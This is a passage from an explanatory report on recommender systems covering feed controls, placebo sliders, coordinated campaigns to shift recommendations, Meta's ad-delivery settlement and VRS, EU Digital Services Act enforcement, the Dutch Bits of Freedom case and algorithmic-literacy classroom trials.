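Watching more news had no measurable effect on political participation, the accuracy of beliefs, polarization or support for democratic norms. In most of the experiments on live feeds, too, changes in exposure did not change attitudes. People spent as much time on YouTube as before, so a platform could make a similar change without losing engagement.

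It is debatable whether the method counts as user control, since the researchers, not the participants, chose the news. Yu and colleagues defend the choice by comparing a feed that shows people only what they want to a diet of ice cream for breakfast and cake for dinner. Users could avoid the objection by choosing for themselves what the software promotes, such as gardening or jazz. But the software works by feeding false records to the recommender, which a platform might start filtering out if many people used it.

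### How many people use the controls

A control that works can still have little effect if few people know about it. Liu, Wu and Resnick also surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States and found that 44 percent did not know the "Not interested" button existed. Among those who did, 83 percent had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, or about 46 percent of everyone surveyed. They rated its effectiveness 3.4 out of 5 on average.

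Having used a button at least once is a low standard, and platforms rarely publish how often people use their controls. Lack of awareness is also only part of the problem. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which researchers showed Facebook users the available settings. The users were glad to learn about the settings but declined to change most of them. They may have been content with their feeds or doubted that the settings would help. Either way, the platform's defaults still determine most of what people see, and Trattner concludes that better controls can't replace safe defaults.

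Plain-language controls may raise these numbers, because typing a sentence is easier than finding a menu. They could also widen the gap between users if mostly confident and well-informed people correct their feeds. Other people's feeds would keep their errors, and any later model trained on written requests would learn mainly from the people who made corrections.

### Controls that do nothing

Satisfaction with a control is poor evidence that it works. In an earlier experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues, people who used a "popularity" slider on a Twitter feed were more satisfied, even though the slider was a placebo that only put the posts in random order.

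Hsu and colleagues, who included Vaccaro, examined whether the slider's effect was really a placebo effect. They considered four explanations:

- People expected a better feed and therefore saw one.
- Clicking a setting felt satisfying by itself.
- People liked having a control available, even if they didn't use it.
- The random order was actually better, because it brought up more varied posts.

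The last explanation would mean the "placebo" had improved the feed. To distinguish between these explanations, Hsu and colleagues showed 762 adults from a random sample of US households a Twitter feed with a working slider, a placebo slider or no slider. They also varied whether the posts were in chronological or random order.

The placebo slider increased satisfaction only slightly, far less than in the original study. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect. Satisfaction rose only among people who used the slider, which fits the first explanation and counts against the idea that merely seeing a control makes people happier. But people chose whether to use it, so those who did may have been more optimistic to begin with.

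The smaller effect means that user ratings of controls are less misleading than the first study implied. Ratings still can't replace checking the feed. Many people struggled to recognise the effect of the working sliders built by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, and people who struggle with that probably can't identify a broken control either.

Hsu and colleagues consider placebo controls rarely ethical but discuss possible exceptions. A platform might ignore requests for more dieting videos from someone with an eating disorder, on the grounds that the person would approve on reflection. Openly refusing the requests would protect the same user without deceiving them.

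### Users who act together

Most controls affect only one person's feed, but recommenders also use each person's behaviour to make predictions about others. Some users exploit this by liking or commenting on posts they think the algorithm suppresses. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (*Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, 2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. On TikTok, readers have organised campaigns to engage more with books by marginalised authors.

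Fedorova and colleagues use game theory to work out when such a campaign can succeed. Their model has three tables, each with a row for every user and a column for every item:

R* → R̃ → R̂

R* contains people's true preferences, R̃ the preferences they express through their behaviour, and R̂ the recommender's estimates. The recommender can't observe every pairing of user and item, so it looks for broad patterns of taste and keeps only the strongest. A pattern's strength is its singular value. If m users each give the same k items a rating of 1, and nobody else rates those items, the pattern's strength is √(m × k).

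Suppose 900 readers like the same 10 bestsellers, while 10 other readers like the same 10 niche books. The first pattern has a strength of about 95 and the second a strength of 10. If the recommender can learn only patterns stronger than 12, it misses the second and recommends bestsellers to the niche readers.

Now suppose 450 of the mainstream readers also rate one of the niche books 0.9. The second pattern's strength rises to about 14, so the recommender learns it and starts to recommend that book to the niche readers. This helps the niche readers, and the mainstream readers' recommendations are just as good as before because they still get bestsellers, which have a higher estimated rating for them.

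The boost has to be the right size. In this example, a rating below about 0.73 leaves the niche pattern too weak for the recommender to learn. A rating above about 1.02 makes the recommender wrongly classify the participants as fans of the niche book and recommend it to them first. The number of participants also matters, because if all 900 mainstream readers boost the book, the recommender treats it as an eleventh bestseller and learns nothing new about the niche readers.

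In general, Fedorova and colleagues show that a campaign can help the minority if its tastes differ enough from the majority's, the recommender explores too little to learn them, and the boost falls within a certain range. The participants also need to care at least slightly about the minority, since they gain nothing for themselves. A campaign can also increase the platform's profits, even if its members see it as a protest, because recommendations become more accurate and, if the platform values engagement, it benefits from the extra ratings.

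Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea offline by fine-tuning a small language model on Goodreads data to recommend young-adult books from 2015. They selected 80 percent of the users who mainly read the 30 most popular books, and had each add one of ten niche books to their records, along with one, three or seven earlier books by the niche authors. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and the model's overall accuracy barely changed.

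Few real campaigns could recruit 80 percent of mainstream readers. Choosing the right boost would also be hard, because Fedorova and colleagues' procedure requires participants to share information about their preferences, and the platform does not reveal how much its recommender can learn. Campaigns with worse aims face the same obstacles, but they can cheaply use bots instead of recruiting readers. Fedorova and colleagues note that their model could also describe bots or coordinated negative reviews, so a platform that makes its recommender more responsive to organised readers may also make it easier to manipulate.

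## Laws, court cases and institutional governance: what the case record shows

Courts and regulators can order a company to change its recommender, while buttons, browser extensions and organised campaigns work on it from the outside. The case with the clearest measurements concerns housing and job advertisements on Facebook. Although advertisers pay for placement, Facebook's ad system is also a recommender, because it predicts how each person will respond to each ad and chooses one to show.

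### How an ad aimed at everyone can miss half of them

Each time Meta has a place for an ad, its software holds an auction among the ads that target that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides it:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Most advertisers set only a budget, and Meta's software chooses the bid for each user.

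Suppose an employer targets every adult in a city, with a bid of 1 and a quality score of 0.005. The model predicts that 3 percent of men and 2 percent of women will click, so the ad is worth 0.035 for a man and 0.025 for a woman. If the best rival ad is worth 0.03 for everyone, the job ad wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. In real auctions, predictions differ from person to person and the rival ads change, so the audience is usually skewed but neither group is completely excluded.

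Competition can skew delivery even if the model expects men and women to click equally often. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, the job ad loses more of the auctions for women. The employer did not exclude anyone in either case.

Researchers separate the platform's influence on who sees an ad from the advertiser's by running two ads at the same time for the same audience and comparing who sees each. Imana and colleagues review several such studies, which found skews by gender and race, including in ads for jobs and education. Global Witness, a campaign group, tested job ads in six countries, and HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* reports that 91 percent of the people who saw the ads for mechanics were men.

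### The 2022 settlement and its arithmetic

In June 2022 the US government accused Meta of breaking the Fair Housing Act, and a court approved a settlement six days later. The US Department of Justice's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms* lists the terms. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum but far too little to matter to a company of its size. More importantly, it stopped using its "Special Ad Audience" tool for housing ads, agreed not to offer housing advertisers any targeting options that relate to protected characteristics, and promised to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to correct skewed ad delivery.

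VRS compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. A user is eligible if they fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one ad of any kind in the past 30 days. For each group, such as women:

eligible ratio = ads of any kind shown to the group's eligible members in 30 days / ads of any kind shown to all eligible users in 30 days

delivery ratio = showings of this ad to the group / all showings of this ad

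variance = ½ × Σ | eligible ratio − delivery ratio |

"Variance" here means the share of showings that would have to move from one group to another for the two ratios to match, which differs from its usual statistical meaning. If the eligible ratio is 50 percent for each sex, an ad with a 91 percent male audience has a variance of ½ × (0.41 + 0.41), or 41 percent.

The eligible ratio counts past ads instead of people. If 100 eligible men saw 60 ads each last month and 100 eligible women saw 40 each, the ratio is 60 to 40, and an ad that goes 60 percent to men has a variance of zero. Any past skew in delivery therefore becomes part of the standard. One defense of this method is that people who open the app more often give Meta more chances to show them an ad. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a plain-language guide to the research by Imana and colleagues, Ebadolahi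 (2025) argues that a fairness goal should not depend on earlier delivery.

VRS measures the variance repeatedly while an ad runs and uses a multiplier to raise or lower the bid for particular viewers. A model uses the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the viewer to predict which adjustment will reduce the variance. The model doesn't receive the viewer's sex or race. To measure the variance, Meta uses the gender that people report and estimates their race from surname and zip code.

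In the auction above, multiplying the bid for women by 1.3 raises the ad's value to 0.031, so women start to see it. Multiplying the bid for men by 0.8 lowers its value to 0.029, so men stop seeing it. Both adjustments close the gap, but only the higher bid lets more people learn about the job.

The Justice Department and Meta agreed on targets in January 2023. They specify what share of housing ads must stay within a given variance over each four-month period:

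| Variance allowed | Ads with at least 300 showings | Ads with at least 1,000 showings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender, up to 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Gender, up to 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, up to 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, up to 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

The consulting firm Guidehouse, which reviews Meta's reports, found in one period that 81.3 percent of ads were within 10 percent on race and 58.8 percent within 5 percent. Meta passed these two tests by only one or two percentage points. Guidehouse also verified that Meta met the targets from May to August 2024. Court oversight was due to run until June 27, 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*.

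Guidehouse's reports are evidence of little beyond compliance. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies. It runs no test ads and receives no information about costs.

The VRS targets also cover only sex and estimated race, although the government's complaint alleged discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin. VRS corrects for each separately, so an ad could in principle meet both targets while rarely reaching Black women.

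### An independent test of reach and cost

Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of VRS. They ran each ad once with a housing label, which they inferred would switch VRS on, and once without. Because a housing ad without the label risks rejection, they used ads for other things, including a hair product, golf, university courses and insurance. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. The test used 36 pairs of ads, half to measure race and half to measure gender.

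Without VRS, all 18 ads in the race tests had a variance above 10 percent. With it, all 18 were below 10 percent and 15 were below 5 percent. In the gender tests, 15 of the 18 ads were below 5 percent even without VRS, so there was less to correct.

This test is partly circular. Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of all the ads that had VRS. Those ads will naturally be close to their own average. Still, ads for products as different as golf and hair care had similar audiences once VRS was on, which is roughly what VRS should achieve.

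VRS also reduced the number of different people who saw an ad by 9.82 percent on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12.02 percent. The second figure mostly follows from the first, because every ad had the same budget. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad. Lawyers call this "levelling down", where the gap narrows because the better-served group loses and the other group gains nothing.

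Singh and Joachims's fairness rules for rankings can't level down in this way because they divide a fixed amount of attention, so whatever one group loses, the other gains. An ad auction has no fixed total for housing ads, so when a housing ad loses a place, an ad for shoes may take it.

Some of the difference in reach could have other causes. The two ads in each pair ran on separate audiences to keep them from bidding against each other, so they faced different competition. The housing label may also change something besides VRS. Imana and colleagues repeated each test on three audiences, which reduces the first problem but not the second.

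They also found ways to meet the targets without helping many people. For example, if men and women each make up half of the eligible showings, an ad has zero variance when 100 men see it once each and one woman sees it 100 times. Counting people instead of showings would fix this.

Every ad also counts equally towards the targets, however many people see it. Imana and colleagues used about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes spending and audience data, to estimate how much this could matter. The target for race lets Meta leave out 19 percent of ads. If those were the ads shown most often, 79 percent of all showings would go uncorrected, compared with 19 percent if Meta left out ads at random. The settlement permits this, but there is no evidence that Meta did it. A reviewer could easily check by comparing how often the ads that pass and fail were shown.

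In another 36 comparisons, the researchers tested a simpler method than VRS. They split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. This nearly always reached more people in every group than a single $20 campaign with VRS. Since a cheaper way to balance an audience exists, the higher cost of VRS comes from how Meta built it. But advertisers seldom know the race of their audience, and the settlement bars Meta from letting housing advertisers target by race or sex. So Meta would have to split the budgets itself, using the same estimates of race that VRS uses.

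All of these figures measure exposure. Neither Guidehouse nor Imana and colleagues tracked whether anyone rented a home. As with job openings, though, a gap in reach can do direct harm. The settlement made audiences more balanced and probably somewhat smaller.

### Job ads and the equality bodies

Meta said in Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it planned to extend VRS beyond housing, and it later did so for job and credit ads in the United States. It had no legal obligation to meet the housing targets there. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label, on three audiences:

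| Label on the ad | Share of the audience who were Black |
| --- | --- |
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The voluntary version barely changed the audience. This evidence comes from only one ad, and Meta might correct real job ads more strongly, but the result fits Imana and colleagues' view that self-regulation is rarely enough.

On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job ads to Dutch Facebook users. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule or system disadvantages one group without adequate justification. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, filed the petition.

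The complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, sets out the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in...*. The Institute treated showing job ads as a service, so equal treatment law applied to Meta as the provider. It accepted Global Witness's tests as enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to refute and, in the Institute's view, did not. The Institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to take measures to neutralise such stereotyping.

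Complainants cannot inspect the algorithm, but under this reasoning they need only show a skewed result, which the company then has to explain. In response, Meta pointed to its limits on how advertisers can target such ads (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). Those limits would not have prevented the skew in the worked example, where the employer targeted everyone.

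France's Défenseur des Droits, a public rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025, after two women's organisations working with Global Witness complained. It gave Meta three months to stop displaying job ads in a discriminatory way, as HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* reports. Meta rejected the finding in November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

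Neither finding binds Meta as a court judgment would, and neither appears to have led to a published change in how Facebook delivers job ads in Europe. Global Witness could repeat its tests to see whether anything has changed. The US settlement, by contrast, sets exact targets, but some of the measures it uses are poorly chosen.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers recommenders in general. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least about a tenth of the EU's population visits each month. The European Commission enforces those rules, while national authorities supervise smaller services. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to its list of the largest services in August 2026.

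| Article | What it requires | Who must comply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | No interface that deceives users or impairs their free choice | Online platforms, except small firms |
| 27 | Terms that disclose the recommender's main parameters; where users have options, an easy way to choose and change them | Online platforms, except small firms |
| 34 | A yearly assessment of systemic risks, including those the recommender creates | The largest services |
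| 35 | Reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | The largest services |
| 37 | A yearly independent audit at the company's expense | The largest services |
| 38 | At least one recommender option that doesn't use profiling | The largest services |
| 40 | Access to data for approved researchers who study systemic risks | The largest services |

Profiling means using personal data to predict what someone will like or do. A feed of the newest posts from followed accounts can meet Article 38.

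These duties constrain designer values to different degrees. Article 27 requires a platform to say which criteria matter most and why, but not to publish its weights. A company could comply by saying that it considers the user's past activity, without revealing that a reply counts ten times as much as a like. Article 38 lets users opt out of the personalised feed but doesn't require the company to change that feed. Articles 34 and 35 go furthest, since they can require a company to change the main recommender. They could also apply to skewed job ads, because discrimination is one of the risks platforms must assess.

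The Act sets no numerical limits like those in the US settlement. Each platform assesses its own risks, and the Commission then judges whether it did so properly. This lets the law cover many kinds of harm without naming each one, but a platform can't tell in advance how much change will be enough. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, describes the obligations on recommenders as largely vague and suggests that the Commission may prefer to wait for platforms to propose changes, because platforms could easily attack a Commission design on technical grounds.

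The Commission also lacks basic information about how people use these options. Fabbri reports that in August 2025 the Commission sought outside experts to model how users and recommenders interact, partly to learn how often people switch to a feed without profiling.

### Fines for paperwork, warnings about feeds

On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the Act. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, gives reasons that include misleading blue checkmarks and an inadequate archive of advertisements. Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA* adds that X had put up barriers to researchers. The decision did not concern how X ranks posts, but outsiders need data to test that ranking.

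The fine most relevant to recommenders is the €200 million the European Commission imposed on the online shop Temu in May 2026 under the Digital Services Act. Temu had not properly assessed how features such as its recommender could spread illegal products, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission treated the poor risk assessment as a particularly serious breach and gave Temu until August 28 to submit a plan to correct it. In July it fined AliExpress €550 million, its largest penalty under the Act at that point, for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal goods (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026).

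The Commission has issued a series of preliminary findings on social media feeds, which are accusations that the company can answer before any decision. In February 2026 it objected to features of TikTok that it considers addictive, including endless scrolling. A fine can reach 6 percent of the parent company's worldwide turnover (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the limit at about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission made similar findings about Instagram and Facebook (NL Times, 2026, *Addictive design*).

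On November 6, 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok's recommender. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feedback loop in which the feed recommends more of a kind of video the more a user interacts with it, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission argues that the resulting "rabbit holes" can damage mental health, especially among minors and vulnerable adults. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

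The Commission alleges that TikTok failed to assess the risk and to take effective measures against it (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). It therefore doesn't have to prove that the feed made any particular teenager ill, which makes the law much easier to enforce. However, TikTok could satisfy part of the complaint with a better assessment, without improving anyone's health.

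The Commission could close this gap by insisting on evidence that mitigation measures are "effective", as Article 35 requires. For example, TikTok could limit how many similar videos a randomly chosen group of users sees in a row, then compare that group with other users on what they watch and how they feel.

The process is slow. The Commission opened its TikTok investigation on February 19, 2024, according to PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case*, and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary view on rabbit holes. Its newest action concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and is set out in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), dated December 3. The Commission says these advertisements have been shown billions of times in the EU. It again alleges a poor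 risk assessment and weak countermeasures, and says that the risk stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four required annual reports.

### The feed that kept switching back

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, got a faster result by going to court. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta offered European users a chronological feed, but it was hard to find, and the app returned to the personalised feed after the user closed it. Bits of Freedom and other European organisations complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. In September, Bits of Freedom sued Meta's Irish subsidiary in Amsterdam.

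The District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom on October 2. According to Fabbri, the court reasoned that a user who selects a feed without profiling has made a deliberate choice, and that moving to another part of the app is not a decision to reverse it. The court also reasoned that making people choose again at every visit causes "choice fatigue" and undermines the autonomy that the Act protects. It ordered Meta to keep users' choices when they changed sections or reopened the app, and to make the option easy to find on several pages where it wasn't. Meta had two weeks to comply, or it would owe €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

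The case was urgent because the Netherlands had a parliamentary election on October 29. Meta replied that the changes would take six to twelve months. On October 28 the appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year, so the old interface was still in place on election day. Meta made the changes on January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling, although technical faults delayed them until mid-March for about 4 percent of users.

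Fabbri sees Meta's arguments as a sign that it never intended to comply, which seems too strong because even the appeal court accepted that two weeks was unrealistic. But the work took about half the shortest time Meta had estimated, so a judge in a later case might reasonably doubt such estimates.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* on March 10, 2026. The appeal was mostly about urgency and penalties. Before the hearing, Meta had withdrawn its challenge to the finding that it had broken the Act, saying it would contest that in separate proceedings. The court held that the case remained urgent after the election because the alleged breach was continuing and affected users' freedom to gather information. It raised the limit on penalties to €10 million, equivalent to 100 days of non-compliance. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million.

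The court rejected Bits of Freedom's argument that a small downward arrow beside the words "For You" was too obscure a sign that another feed existed, because the judges thought most people would recognise a drop-down menu. Bits of Freedom also complained that users who gave up profiling lost important functions of the app, but it had not attached a formal claim to this complaint, so the court did not rule on it. The order therefore requires Meta to remember the user's choice, but not to make the alternative feed equally good.

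Meta took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in May 2026, and it was still pending at the end of July. The Supreme Court can decide whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but won't reassess the facts. If Meta wins, it could be able to restore the interface used in the rest of the EU. Meta has argued that the Commission and European regulators should decide such questions, not national courts. In May 2026 Ireland's regulator opened two formal investigations into Facebook, partly about whether users can select and change their preferred recommender.

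The case provides good evidence of compliance, because anyone in the Netherlands can open the app and check whether it keeps their choice. It doesn't show whether Dutch users are better off. Neither the judgment nor Fabbri's account reports how many people chose the feed without profiling, and Fabbri ends by asking whether users will use their new control. Those who do may see a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources, as happened in Meta's 2020 experiment with a chronological feed.

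Researchers could learn more by comparing Dutch users with users in neighbouring countries before and after January 2026. Both groups had the same app until then, but afterwards only the Dutch version kept a user's choice of feed. If use of the chronological feed rose sharply in the Netherlands, the old design had been suppressing demand for it. If use hardly changed, people either prefer the personalised feed or don't care enough to switch.

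### Who gets to set the values

None of these institutions removed value judgements from the recommender. In the US case, Meta and the Justice Department negotiated them. They decided to accept a 10 percent imbalance for most ads, to count ad showings rather than people, and to let more ads miss the target for race than for gender. A court approved the settlement, and an outside firm checks whether Meta meets the targets but is not asked to judge whether they are the right ones.

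People affected by the system mostly entered the process as complainants. Women's organisations brought the Dutch and French cases and established that there was a problem, but Meta could then choose the remedy, as long as it worked. Bits of Freedom had more influence because it asked for specific changes to the interface, and the judges accepted some and refused others.

Co-design would involve affected people earlier, while designers are still choosing what to measure. Renters would be unlikely to accept a metric that counts one woman who sees an ad 100 times as much as 100 men who see it once. But some renters might accept a smaller total audience in return for a fairer one, while others would want as many people as possible to see each listing. Landlords would object to paying 12 percent more per person. A co-design process therefore needs a rule for settling disagreements, such as a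 vote or a final decision by the regulator, and that rule affects whose values win.

Imana and colleagues suggest letting individuals switch off Meta's predictions of relevance for housing, job and credit ads while keeping them for other products. This would avoid having to find one standard for everyone. But as with other settings, the default would still determine what most jobseekers see.

Public broadcasters start with values set outside the organisation. The BBC's royal charter gives it public purposes that include providing impartial news and supporting learning, but its staff still have to decide what a recommender should measure. Suppose one recommender persuades 100 documentary fans to watch an extra hour each week, and another persuades 60 people who never watch documentaries to try half an hour. The first adds 100 hours of viewing but no new viewers, while the second adds 30 hours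 and 60 new viewers. The charter's wording doesn't settle which recommender supports learning better, and these figures don't show whether anyone learned anything.

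## Trials and surveys of algorithmic literacy

Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands can now keep a feed that doesn't use profiling, but the option helps only those who know about it and have a reason to want it. Algorithmic literacy means knowing that algorithms select content, how they do so, and how to judge and influence them. Teaching it can improve recommendations only if people act on what they learn.

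### Awareness, knowledge, judgement and action

If a video app keeps showing someone dieting tips, awareness means realising that software chose the videos for them, and knowledge means understanding that the app treats watching a video to the end as a sign of interest. Judgement means working out whether the recommendations are good for them, and perhaps recognising that a feed full of dieting tips is no evidence that everyone is dieting. Action could mean pressing "Not interested", resetting the feed or closing the app.

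People can have one of these without the others. A viewer who has never heard of watch time may still skip the dieting videos, which works just as well. Another may have a detailed but wrong theory of the algorithm. Researchers call people's own explanations "folk theories", and people act on them whether or not they are true.

*Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy* (Gagrčin, Naab and Grub, 2024) reviews 169 works published between 2000 and September 2023. It divides literacy into cognitive (awareness and knowledge), affective (feelings and attitudes towards algorithms) and behavioural parts. The cognitive part was covered in 117 works, the affective part in 79 and the behavioural part in only 40, with some works covering more than one.

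Even studies of knowledge mostly record what people believe. Among the 117 cognitive works, 102 covered how users think algorithms operate, and 15 compared users' answers with facts. Platforms keep their formulas secret and change them often, so answers are hard to mark right or wrong. Researchers can still ask about undisputed facts, such as whether Facebook personalises its feed.

Users' actions are harder to score. Some users train the feed to suit their goals, some go along with it, some try to trick it, and some leave the platform. Gagrčin and colleagues found that most studies describe these responses without checking whether they work, and that researchers often assume literacy brings benefits but rarely test for them.

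### The chain from a lesson to less harm

A literacy programme relies on a chain of effects:

lesson → knowledge → action → changed feed → less harm

A course has less effect when only some pupils learn something new from it and only some of those act on it. Suppose 100 pupils get 20 unwanted videos each a week, or 2,000 in total. A course teaches 30 of them about a button they didn't know, and half of those start using it. If the button prevents 11 percent of unwanted videos, as "Not interested" did in Mozilla's audit of YouTube, the class gets 33 fewer a week, a fall of less than 2 percent. A better course that taught 60 pupils about the button would prevent 66. But if the original course taught a button that prevented 88 percent, the figure in the later sock-puppet audit, the class would get 264 fewer. In this example, improving the button helps much more than improving the course.

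The last step, from a changed feed to changed attitudes, is also uncertain, because most experiments that changed live feeds did not measurably change attitudes. Studies that measure only knowledge therefore test only the start of this chain, and studies that measure what people intend to do test only slightly more of it.

### A simulated social network in Finnish classrooms

In *Classroom Activities and New Classroom Apps for Enhancing Children's Understanding*, Vartiainen, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested a four-hour course with 209 pupils (129 fifth graders and 80 eighth graders) in twelve Finnish classes. Its two workshops covered data collection, profiling, engagement and recommendation.

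In the first workshop, pupils played a game in pairs, building a profile of a mystery person from clues such as the music the person played and the places they shared. The pupils then listed what a platform could collect about them. In the second workshop, they used Somekone, a simulated social network that looks like Instagram. One pupil in each pair scrolled through pictures while the other used a second device to watch the system record each action.

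Pope, Kahila and colleagues explain in *An XAI Social Media Platform for Teaching K-12 Students AI-Driven Profiling* that Somekone gives each picture an engagement score based on viewing time, likes, comments and other responses. For example, a pupil who looked at a picture for 7.1 seconds and liked it produced a score of 3 out of 10. Somekone adds up these scores by topic to make a profile, then finds classmates with similar profiles and recommends pictures they engaged with. The second device shows the next pictures in the feed and why the system picked them. Pupils can also switch to other recommendation methods, including random selection, and use a map to find which pictures they have become unlikely to see.

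Somekone lets pupils watch a feedback loop form in minutes. It also shows them that their own scrolling changes what their classmates see, which is hard to notice on a real platform. Its default set has only 727 pictures, and real platforms use more complicated models.

Pupils took a test before the first workshop and again about a week after the second. They had to explain how Instagram learns about a user called Jarmo, how other users affect what it recommends to him, and how it gets him to spend more time there. The researchers sorted the answers by how well each explained the mechanism. The table shows the best and worst categories, based on 183 pupils before the course and 191 after it.

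| Question | Most advanced answers, before → after (%) | No relevant or correct answer, before → after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How Instagram learns about Jarmo | 9.8 → 30.9 | 15.3 → 16.2 |
| How other users affect his recommendations | 2.7 → 16.2 | 57.4 → 35.6 |
| How it gets him to stay longer | 0.5 → 9.4 | 22.4 → 13.1 |

On the second question, the number of pupils who could explain that similar users shape each other's recommendations rose from about 5 to 31, but 68 still gave no correct answer, even after watching this happen on a screen. The share who couldn't name any data that Instagram collects didn't fall, so the course mainly helped pupils who already had some idea of what it collects.

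Pupils also rated their "data agency", their sense that they understand and can influence how platforms use their data. Ratings rose on all eleven statements, and nine of the increases were statistically significant. The share who agreed that they understood how social media collects information rose from 65 to 91 percent, and the share who agreed that they knew how recommendations work rose from 52 to 80 percent. The effect sizes for these two statements were 0.63 and 0.46, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

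Vartiainen and colleagues describe no control group, and they did not test the pupils again after the one-week post-test. Some of the improvement could come from answering the same questions twice, or from pupils learning what the researchers wanted to hear. These effects seem unlikely to explain the better answers about similar users, which few children would come up with unaided. They are a more serious concern for the self-ratings, since pupils who have just spent four hours on a subject will feel better informed. The test also didn't record what pupils did on their real accounts.

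A stronger trial would randomly choose which classes take the course first and compare them with classes still waiting. Randomising whole classes keeps pupils from passing the lesson on to the control group, but it makes the results less precise because classmates tend to resemble each other. The usual correction is

effective number of pupils = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of pupils, m the number per class, and ρ the share of the variation in results that lies between classes. With 209 pupils in 12 classes and a ρ of 0.1, the trial would be only as precise as one with about 79 unrelated pupils. It would need many more classes to detect a modest change in behaviour.

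### Programmes that use pupils' own feeds

Gagrčin and colleagues found few evaluations of literacy teaching in schools from the period they cover, but those they found reported gains in awareness and resilience. They describe an after-school programme by Adams-Grigorieff in which students investigated and experimented with their favourite platforms over 11 sessions. The students' understanding and sense of agency grew steadily. Eleven sessions give students time to try something, see how the feed changes and try again, which a two-day visit by researchers can't offer.

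Working with real platforms may also help pupils apply what they learn. Kondo, Dunnell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interactive visualizations for adolescents to understand and challenge algorithmic profiling* that lessons from games and simulations often stay abstract because they have little to do with pupils' own online lives. They built Algorithmic Mirror, which turns a person's viewing history into a map. Each video is a dot, coloured by whether the person watched it on YouTube, TikTok or Netflix, and similar videos sit close together.

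The 27 participants, aged 12 to 16, uploaded histories of 100 to 60,000 videos, covering up to five years. In interviews, they recognised how much data the platforms had kept and questioned how algorithms categorised their interests. The findings concern awareness and judgement, and they come from a small group without a comparison class. The map shows what the researchers' software infers from the history, which may differ from the platforms' own profiles.

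Somekone shows how a recommender works but uses an invented setting, while Algorithmic Mirror uses real viewing histories but cannot show the platforms' calculations. Researchers could use both in one trial, then ask pupils to upload their histories again three months later to see whether their viewing had changed. They would also need a record of the recommendations to see whether the feed had changed.

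### Young adults who know more and intend to do less

Knowing how a feed works doesn't necessarily make people try to improve it. *When knowing more means doing less* (Chung, 2025) surveyed 348 Americans aged 18 to 25. Those who scored higher on awareness and knowledge of algorithms trusted social media content less and thought they saw a narrower range of views. They were also less inclined to correct misinformation, for example by warning others in a comment, sharing better information or reporting the post.

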